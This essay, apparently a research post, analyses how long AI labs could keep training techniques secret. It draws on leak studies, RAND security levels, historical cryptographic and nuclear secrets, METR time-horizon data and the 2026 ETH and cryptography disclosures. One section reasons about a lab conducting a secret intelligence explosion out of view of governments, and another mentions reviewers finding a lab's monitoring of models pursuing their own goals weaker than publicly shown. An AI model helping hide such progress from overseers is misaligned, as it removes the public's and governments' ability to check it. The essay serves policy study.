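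*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis of 317 AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion while still private. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight of them had led five or more papers or preprints. The study left out blog posts and company technical reports, where many labs now announce their work, so it understates how much they disclose. One researcher who commented on the study pointed out that drug companies can patent what they publish, whereas AI companies gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the transformer, but according to another commenter, nobody has paid Google for using them.

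The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The team made several criteria stricter and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which gives the 2025 average as 41. Without those four, the average would have been about 50. But some companies did become much less open. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

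The total score covers many things besides technique, such as how people use the models. The part on basic model information is more relevant here, and six of the 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero on it. DeepSeek and Alibaba release model weights but still had low totals, at 32 and 26.

### How techniques leak

A lab's techniques can leak even if it publishes nothing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on AI and security for a RAND study and listed 44 ways an outsider might obtain a technique. Most of these also apply to model weights. Six are specific to techniques, largely because people can explain an idea in conversation but can't recite a model's trillions of weights.

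The experts were most concerned about staff, who may say too much to a friend, at a conference or at a party, or may be recruited by rivals or foreign governments. They also thought that even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could use several routes to a lab's secrets, because those routes depend on the lab's own mistakes or on former employees. These are judgements of what is feasible, and nobody has measured how often labs lose techniques in each way.

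Changing jobs is legal and common. California, where several of the largest labs are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. In June 2025 Meta hired Trapit Bansal, whom OpenAI had credited as a foundational contributor to o1. By then DeepSeek had published a way to train such models, so Meta did not need him for the basic idea, but he could still bring tacit knowledge. Britain restricts such moves more. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff there had agreements barring them from working for a competitor for up to a year.

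A product can reveal some of the techniques used to build it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a subtle training trick, which leaves almost no trace in the finished model, with the concept of a reasoning model, which outsiders could easily notice and copy.

The existence of an advance usually leaks before the method does. In November 2026, more than two dozen people spoke to Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). They were concerned that the labs' models were becoming powerful faster than people were learning to control them. A rival could learn from this that the labs had something worth looking for, but not how they had built it.

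Theft can go unnoticed for a long time. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Starting in 2022, he had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and the systems that run them, while planning his own company in China. Google did not find out until late 2023. The material was far too long for anyone to memorise, but its size alone did not protect it.

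Cases about know-how that employees take to a new job are harder to win. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had said too little about what OpenAI itself had done, but allowed xAI to amend it. The ruling did not settle whether any secrets had reached OpenAI. Even a successful lawsuit cannot make a technique secret again, though the threat of one may discourage a rival from using the technique.

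### How long industrial secrets last

To measure how fast technical secrets leak in other industries, the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American manufacturing firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). When a firm decided to develop a major new product or process, its rivals typically knew within 12 to 18 months. They typically had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year. This information reached them through staff who changed jobs, informal contact between engineers, suppliers, customers, patents and the study of finished products.

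Processes tended to leak more slowly than products, since a firm can use a process without showing it to anyone. A training technique is a process, so it might stay secret longer than Mansfield's average. But AI researchers change jobs often and many of them know each other, which could make it leak sooner.

If a technique leaks at a constant rate and stays secret for a year on average, it has a 78% chance of staying secret for three months and a 14% chance of lasting two years. But rivals may also discover it for themselves. In the earlier example, five quick rivals had a combined rediscovery rate of 0.25 a month. Leaks add 1/12, or about 0.08, which brings the total to 0.33 a month. The average life of the secret falls from four months to three, and its chance of surviving three months falls from 47% to 37%. If rivals were as slow as those in ordinary research, the secret would be more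 likely to end through a leak than through rediscovery.

### What it takes to protect a technique

RAND's main recommendation for protecting techniques is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information they need. This helps because a secret is less likely to leak when fewer people know it. If each person who knows a secret has an independent chance p of leaking it each year, the chance that N people keep it for t years is (1 − p)^(Nt). With p at 1%, the chance of keeping a secret for six months would be 0.7% for a thousand people and 86% for thirty.

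The 1% rate is only an illustration, and leaks are not independent, since one badly run team may be responsible for several. But a thousand people is so many more than thirty that the number with access would still matter a great deal at other rates. Aschenbrenner's claim that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of a breakthrough is therefore important, if true.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger opponent.

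| Level | Opponent, with budget for one operation | What it requires of the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, up to $1,000 | Basic security, with little effect on work |
| 2 | Individual professionals, up to $10,000 | Good industry practice; teams share sensitive results only with people who need them |
| 3 | Criminal groups, up to $1 million, and insiders | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff, no personal devices |
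| 4 | Leading state agencies, up to $10 million | Isolated networks, limits on travel and remote work, checks on leaving the building |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states, up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, vetted staff, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

Many frontier labs may already have the first two levels. The third begins to slow people down, and the last two would change how a lab operates and might require government help. Some of the buildings and staff checks would take years, so a lab that discovered something decisive could not reach the fifth level in time unless it had started long before. The experts disagreed about whether such measures are worth the cost. Several from cybersecurity doubted the need for advanced physical protection, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought it essential against a determined state.

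Compartments also make it harder to combine ideas. If a lab divided its ideas evenly among ten compartments, only about a tenth of all possible pairs of ideas would share a compartment. A senior person could see all ten, but would then know almost everything. At the fifth level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, a rule that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider particularly difficult in AI research. An AI tool with broad access inside the lab, such as a coding assistant, could also reveal one team's work to another.

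### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Some technical secrets have lasted for years. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need, because the recipient can publish one key for encrypting messages and keep a different one private for reading them. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle, but he did not have a practical method.

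Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found one in 1973. It works as follows:

1. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n.
2. The sender turns the message into a number m, and sends the remainder when mⁿ is divided by n.
3. The recipient uses p and q to recover m. Nobody knew a practical way for an eavesdropper to work out p and q from a large enough n.

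Another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a related way for two people to agree on a key in public.

Outside the agency, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described a method almost identical to Cocks's. GCHQ therefore had Ellis's idea to itself for nearly seven years and Cocks's method for less than four. It kept its own role secret until December 1997.

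The people who knew seem to have been a small number of GCHQ mathematicians and officials and some of their counterparts at the US National Security Agency (NSA), though nobody has published a count. The secret ended when later inventors rediscovered the work, and there is no sign that they had heard about the British version. Few people outside government studied cryptography in the 1970s, yet the rediscovery took only a few years, so even a small field can produce a rival inventor in that time.

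GCHQ gained little from its lead because the calculations were slow on the computers of the time and the agency did not put the method into general use. The secret was easier to keep with no product for anyone to examine, but GCHQ also had no advantage to preserve.

### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA

IBM kept a secret for longer while using it in a product that anyone could study. In the early 1970s the company was designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and by 1974 its designers knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how that difference changes as it passes through the cipher. Some changes are more common than others, and the pattern reveals information about the key. IBM chose the cipher's internal tables to make these patterns weak.

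The US government adopted the DES cipher as a standard in 1977 and published its tables. Outsiders could see that the designers had chosen the tables carefully but did not know why, and some suspected a hidden weakness. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had decided not to explain its choice, because the explanation would have revealed an attack, already known to the NSA, that worked against many other ciphers.

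Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, and published it in 1990. They noticed that the DES cipher resisted it unusually well, and that small changes would have made DES much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about the attack by 1974, so it had stayed secret for at least 16 years. The design team was small, but the number of people who knew at the NSA has never become public.

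This is a closer parallel to a hidden AI technique than the GCHQ case. Banks and businesses around the world used a product that depended on the secret, and nobody published the attack during the thirteen years that the design was public. The parallel has limits, though. Very few academics were looking for such attacks in 1977, whereas thousands of people now look for better ways to train models. Secrets that lasted this long are also more likely to become famous than those that leaked within weeks.

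### When silence gave the secret away

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred from a lack of papers that a secret existed. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without outside cause. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a library in Voronezh to look for foreign scientists' responses to the discovery. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build its own.

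American physicists and journal editors began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940. Many people knew about the arrangement, but the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred it less than two years later from the absence of those papers in the journals, and he wrote to Stalin about it in 1942. The Soviet government restarted its nuclear research later that year, but it is unclear how much his letter contributed, because Soviet spies had already sent home a British report on the bomb in 1941.

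Flerov could infer that the project existed, but not how the bomb worked. Spies supplied much of that information. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the Soviets received about 10,000 pages of technical material. The design of the American plutonium bomb came from two separate sources, so they could check that it was genuine. The US government also published an official account, the Smyth Report, within days of the bombing of Hiroshima. It left out important details, but Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years anyway. Skills such as knowing which research problems are promising were much harder to steal.

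A lab that stops publishing on only one subject risks the kind of inference Flerov made. DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers carries that risk if outsiders can tell which subjects are missing. A company that publishes almost nothing gives fewer clues. The size of the literature also helps hide a gap, since a few missing papers are hard to notice when hundreds appear every day. Rivals may still notice when several well-known researchers stop writing about a topic at the same time.

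### What secrecy costs

Yin and Wang's *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) studied 19 programming contests in which people submitted almost 46,000 solutions to very hard mathematical problems. In the earlier contests, everyone could see and build on the best solution so far. The later ones hid all solutions for the first two days. Periods when solutions were visible produced about 2.3 times as many new records as periods of the same length when they were hidden.

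Within a single contest, records also came faster once the closed phase ended. This is fairly good evidence that openness helped, because records usually become rarer as a contest goes on. But it does not mean that progress was 2.3 times as fast, because people who can copy the leader's solution can set many records with tiny improvements.

Secrecy also held back some competitors more than others. In data-science contests with hidden solutions, the record holder kept setting new records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of attempts so far. In Yin and Wang's model, the leader's rate falls only in proportion to 1/ln n, so it halves between the hundredth attempt and the ten-thousandth, while the others' rate falls to a hundredth of what it was.

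Yin and Wang suggest the same may happen in AI. If so, secrecy would slow the whole field but help the leader stay ahead. However, the contests lasted only days or months, and a contestant has no colleagues to keep secrets from. Rivals also could not hire the leader or train on the leader's answers. A lab with strict compartments would face some of the same problem as outsiders, since many of its own staff could not see its best work.

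Secrecy can also make hiring harder. Semafor reports that before ChatGPT, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. A researcher who has published nothing for three years also has less to show the next employer, so a secretive lab may have to offer more money or a more interesting project.

Secrecy can be an advantage for risky ideas. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) studied research by US security agencies in the early Cold War. Managers in an open organisation may refuse even a small trial of a strange idea, because they will share the blame if it goes wrong. In a secretive one, researchers can run the trial without telling their managers and ask for approval once they have evidence that the idea works.

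One example is CORONA, the first American spy satellite. In the 1950s the head of the Air Force would not allow his staff to build even a mock-up without his approval, and he refused to start serious development. The planners then proposed to cancel the project publicly and restart it in secret under the CIA. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 changed many officials' minds about satellites, so it is hard to tell how much the secrecy helped.

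The other main example is MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to learn mind control, in which staff gave LSD to people without their knowledge. Senior managers avoided learning the details, and the research went on for about a decade before its director concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful. Secrecy had protected a bad idea as well as a good one. The argument may also apply less to companies, since investors often reward risks that a public official would be blamed for taking. Still, these examples suggest that a small, closed team might pursue an unpopular approach, such as Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, for longer than an open lab would.

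### What the long-lived secrets had in common

The table compares the two cryptographic secrets with the plutonium bomb on RAND's six properties. The bomb's design reached the Soviet Union before the first test.

| Property | Public-key cryptography | Differential cryptanalysis | Plutonium bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few lines of algebra | A method that fits in one paper | A simple principle, but a long and detailed design |
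| Access | A small circle | A small design team and part of the NSA | Many scientists at a large laboratory |
| Medium | Heads and classified reports | Heads and internal documents | Heads, documents, drawings and parts |
| Observability | None, because GCHQ barely used it | Traces in a public cipher that outsiders could not interpret | Low until the first explosion |
| Transferability | High | High, since it worked on many ciphers | Low for anyone without plutonium |
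| Shelf life | Less than four years before rediscovery | At least 16 years before rediscovery | Decades of military value |

Few people had access to the two secrets that lasted, and both were hard to observe from outside. Each was small enough for one person to remember, so a compact idea doesn't necessarily leak quickly. Both were also useful to almost anyone who learned them, which gave people a reason to steal them, but there is no evidence that anyone did. One lasted longer than the other mainly because outsiders took much longer to rediscover it.

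A training technique can be as hard for outsiders to observe as other well-kept technical secrets, but a large lab would find it harder to limit access, because its engineers need to see the training code to run it. A lab that restricted a new technique to thirty people from the day of its discovery might keep it secret for the few months that a fast takeoff would require, but those thirty people would have to do all the work that depended on it.

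## Whether research done by AI makes hiding easier or harder

A group small enough to keep a secret is too small to do much research. AI that does research could remove that limit, because a few senior researchers could direct thousands of copies of a model without telling the rest of the company what the copies had found. But rivals with similar models can use them to work on the same problems and may get the same answers.

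### A secret intelligence explosion

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion think a lab could get through most of one before outsiders noticed. Labs sell their best models today because they need the revenue. Once a lab's models can do research as well as its staff, it might gain more from using them to build better models than from selling them, and it could sell weaker models for revenue. It would also have reasons to keep quiet, since rivals might race harder if they knew, a foreign government might try to steal the model, and the lab's own government might stop the work or take it over.

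AI workers also make a secret easier to keep. They don't change jobs or socialize outside the company, and the company can read everything they write and delete it afterwards. In the earlier illustration, thirty people had an 86% chance of keeping a secret for six months. If AI reduced that number to ten, the chance would rise to 95%. The company could also monitor its remaining staff and tell each of them as little as possible.

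That calculation includes only people, though. An AI's work is stored in files, so a spy who copied the right ones would get all of it at once. A spy who stole the model might be able to use it to rediscover the technique. If a lab replaced most of its researchers with AI, the risk of leaks through gossip would fall, but the risk from hackers would rise.

A company cannot hide its data centres, which are visible from space, but they look the same whether they serve customers or run research, and the company would have built most of them before the explosion began. To notice anything odd, an outsider would need to know how much compute the company's public models use.

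Raising money in secret is harder, since investors like to see users and revenue. Guesses at the cost of an intelligence explosion run from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10–100 billion as a middle range. Private investors have funded projects in that middle range before. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money and the Gorgon gas project in Australia about $54 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A company could probably cover the lower part of the range without showing the public its best model, but it would have to share some of the secret with its investors.

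Staff might also speak out, but a researcher who said that AI was massively speeding up the company's work would be hard to tell apart from the many people who have exaggerated what AI can do. Internal documents or samples of the AI's research would be more convincing. The employees who told a reporter in November 2026 that they were worried about unreleased models revealed very little about the models themselves.

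Two other objections seem stronger, to the extent they are true. A lab may need data from millions of customers to train a powerful model, which would force it to release something close to its best. Foreign intelligence agencies might also find out about the project anyway, which would give a government less reason to keep it secret, although the public and smaller rivals could still be unaware of it. Even people who take the argument seriously can think a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely.

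A partly secret speed-up from AI-run research is easier to imagine than a fully secret one. If a lab's progress speeds up but it releases models as often as before, each release will be a bigger jump for everyone outside, even though the staff saw steady improvement.

### What a six-month lead is worth

A lead of a fixed length is worth more when progress is faster, because more happens each month. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation group METR, introduced one measure of progress, a model's "time horizon", which is the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon of leading models, measured mostly on software tasks, is doubling about every 3.6 months.

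If the horizon doubles every D months, a lead of L months multiplies it by 2^(L/D). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead multiplies it by 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. The best public models can now do some tasks that take a person 27 hours, so a follower six months behind would be able to do some that take about eight and a half hours.

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
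|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 6 months | 1.8× | 3.2× | 10× |
| 12 months | 3.3× | 10× | 100× |

Faster research could also make leads shorter. In the earlier example with five quick rivals and ordinary leaks, a secret lasted three months on average. If AI doubled the speed of everyone's research but people leaked at the same rate as before, the secret would last 1.7 months on average. The holder would do twice as much research each month, so that time would be worth 3.4 months at the old pace, only slightly more than the original three. If only the holder's research doubled in speed, the secret would still last three months and would be worth six at the old pace.

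So it matters a lot who gets the speed-up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated how much AI was accelerating research at the lab. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and research done by AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If a rival had stayed at the old pace, a six-month lead would grow within a year to 18 months of the rival's work. But OpenAI describes a similar acceleration, so the labs closest to Anthropic are probably speeding up too, though smaller groups may not be.

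The speed-up may not continue at the same rate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that Anthropic doubled its pace without running short of chips for experiments, which counts against the view that compute is already a tight limit, though he thinks it could become one later. Some techniques also show their value only at a larger scale than anyone has tried, and a lab cannot find those faster than its supply of chips grows, however many AI researchers it has. This limit would slow an intelligence explosion at any lab, and a lab trying to avoid attention could hardly respond by building more data centres.

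### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's long tasks mostly have answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes others the group tried that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A lab looking for a decisive technique needs to choose its research direction well, and that choice is more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

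Everyday work also seems to be harder for AI than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates come from the models' scores on a general index rather than direct tests, so part of the difference may be conversion error. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If that is right, a six-month lead lengthens the horizon for real research by less than a factor of 3.2.

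The number of hours a task takes is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly regularly with length, so the problem affects comparisons between older models more than between current ones.

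ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Within that range, a six-month lead multiplies the time horizon by between 2.9 and 3.6. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make the growth look slower than it is. This possible bias remains untested.

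None of this measures a company's power, because influence isn't proportional to the length of the tasks its AI can do. A company whose AI can do tasks three times as long as its rival's might have far more influence or hardly any more, depending on what it can do with the results.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 two labs solved the same famous problem within days of each other. It concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each on three variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the hardest cases, for some fixed c above zero.

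OpenAI's model found a method that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the main part of the method's running time is 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. As n grows, this exponent shrinks relative to n, so it eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c. Anthropic also published a refutation. Its model made the core discovery on 16 October, according to Voss (2026) in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*.

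| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | OpenAI releases 712 mathematics papers |
| 16 October | Anthropic's model finds its core algorithm |
| 26 October | OpenAI and then Anthropic publish refutations |
| By 28 October | Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali post simpler proofs |
| 28 November | An "elementary" refutation is available |

The simpler proofs show that an advantage is short-lived once a method is public. Outside experts understood the result and improved the explanation within two days. A month later, Cook (2026) wrote about a still simpler version in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

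The two original discoveries are harder to interpret, because OpenAI's date of discovery is not public. Anthropic may have published when it did because OpenAI had just announced its result, so the shared publication date is weak evidence that the labs made their discoveries at about the same time. But if the discoveries were ten days apart or less, chance is a poor explanation. If two labs worked independently, each with a constant daily chance of solving a problem and an average time of 20 months, they would finish within ten days of each other only 1.6% of the time.

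This could easily have happened because both companies' models learn from much the same mathematical literature, and anyone who tests a model on famous open problems in computer science is likely to try this one. When models become good enough to solve it, several labs may succeed within weeks. After OpenAI's release of 6 October, everyone also knew that AI could now produce such results in bulk, which gave rivals a reason to attempt harder problems.

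A leak is also possible. A rival that heard a rumour that the hypothesis was false would have known which way to look. Nobody has produced evidence of such a rumour, and the two algorithms seem to differ. Voss reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates a threshold of 2^131,071, or roughly 10^39,456, for the better version of OpenAI's algorithm. The different thresholds are weak evidence of separate work, because two teams could develop one leaked idea in different ways.

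Shared targets and similar models seem the most likely explanation on the available evidence. The case is still weak evidence of how long a lab could keep a valuable technique secret. Neither company could have used its algorithm, because both thresholds are far beyond any input that a computer could store. Both companies also gained prestige by publishing.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

OpenAI and Anthropic had much more reason to hide the weaknesses in cryptography that they disclosed on 5 December. They have not named the affected algorithms and are still withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The US government already knew about the discoveries and had alluded to them in an announcement on 2 December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

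It is unclear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. Both test what their models could do to widely used cryptography, so they had a shared target. They describe their discoveries as separate, but both worked closely with the government on what to disclose, and information could have passed between them that way. Without dates or methods, outsiders cannot check how independent the discoveries were.

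Anthropic and OpenAI seem to expect others to make the same discovery before long. They had planned to take several years to move their systems to newer cryptography, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They also point out that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. The faster schedule is only weak evidence of how long they think the secret will last, because the damage could be great enough to justify moving early even if rediscovery were fairly unlikely.

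They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards are necessary because if a model can find something, everyone who can use that model has a chance of finding it too. A lab that used AI to discover a training technique would have the same problem once it started selling access to the AI. It could train the model to refuse such requests, but that would be difficult when many customers want help with machine learning. A lab's safeguards also have no effect on other companies' open-weight models, the best of which were about three months behind in December.

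This changes the earlier estimate of how long a secret lasts, which assumed that rivals find it at a constant rate. Suppose instead that only a model above a certain level can find the technique, that rivals will have such a model in three months, and that they then need another two months on average. The secret lasts five months on average and is fairly safe for the first three. Under a constant rate with the same average, it would have only a 55% chance of lasting three months. A lab with a clear lead in models could therefore keep a technique secret through a short takeoff more reliably than the earlier estimate implies. A lab whose rival has an equally good unreleased model would have almost no safe period, and OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been in roughly that position in mathematics in October 2026.

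### AI as a reader of the literature

AI could also change how many useful ideas go unnoticed in published papers. If 100,000 copies of a model split the 9.4 billion pairs of computer science papers from 2025 and spent ten seconds on each pair, they would finish in 11 days. Swanson needed an expert to judge which of the connections his software found were meaningful, but a language model can read both papers and make a first judgement.

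After reading a paper, an AI model can write the code for a small experiment to test the technique. In METR's tests, models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation tasks, which make up much of the work of trying out a published technique. The experiments still need chips, so a good first judgement of which techniques to test matters as much as it did for human readers.

AI models have so far done extremely well on questions that somebody had already asked, as OpenAI's 712 papers and the two refutations show. They did badly when METR asked them to come up with useful new evaluations, which mostly requires deciding what is worth doing. Making a model train faster is a goal with a clear score, and many labs can give it to an AI. An AI is probably less likely to see that an obscure method from physics could become a new way to generate images, because nobody would have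 given it that goal.

If this pattern holds, AI will shorten the time that obvious techniques stay secret but won't affect some of the stranger ones. Labs that search the same papers with similar models will tend to pick the same promising pairs. A lab with a much better model would find things in the public literature that others missed.

AI also increases the number of papers to read. Skimming the 712 papers that OpenAI released in one day would take almost 24 hours at two minutes each, and Lance Fortnow's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, mentions complaints about how badly they were written. Fortnow observes that readers can now ask an AI to help them through a difficult step in a proof. He found Claude better at writing up results than the unreleased OpenAI model, though perhaps not as good at proving them. So one lab's public model can help outsiders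 understand what another lab's private model has found, as long as the result is published.

### What outsiders can learn about unreleased models

The law gives governments some information about models that the public has not seen. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default, and the public has no right to see them under the state's public records law. The act also protects some employees who report serious dangers.

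The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or of the developer knowing that it will. The rules apply to models for the European market, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside them. A highly efficient technique might also keep a powerful model below the threshold. Officials are more likely to learn that a strong model exists than how the company made it.

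Companies also publish some information themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on how it covers unreleased models, and Anthropic identifies one of the models only as "Model 2". For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the fuller internal version. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing goals of their own was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

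Anthropic had the right to veto or redact any part of that review and did neither, but it did redact in November. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the acceleration of research, and described its aim as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The public therefore knows that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled and that AI is probably the main reason, but not much about how the company did it. A rival can learn from this that the speed-up is possible. METR's staff know more, so a few people outside Anthropic have information that the public lacks.

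Reviews also take time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgement on 5 November, 113 days later. At the current pace, the time horizon of the best models doubles in slightly less time.
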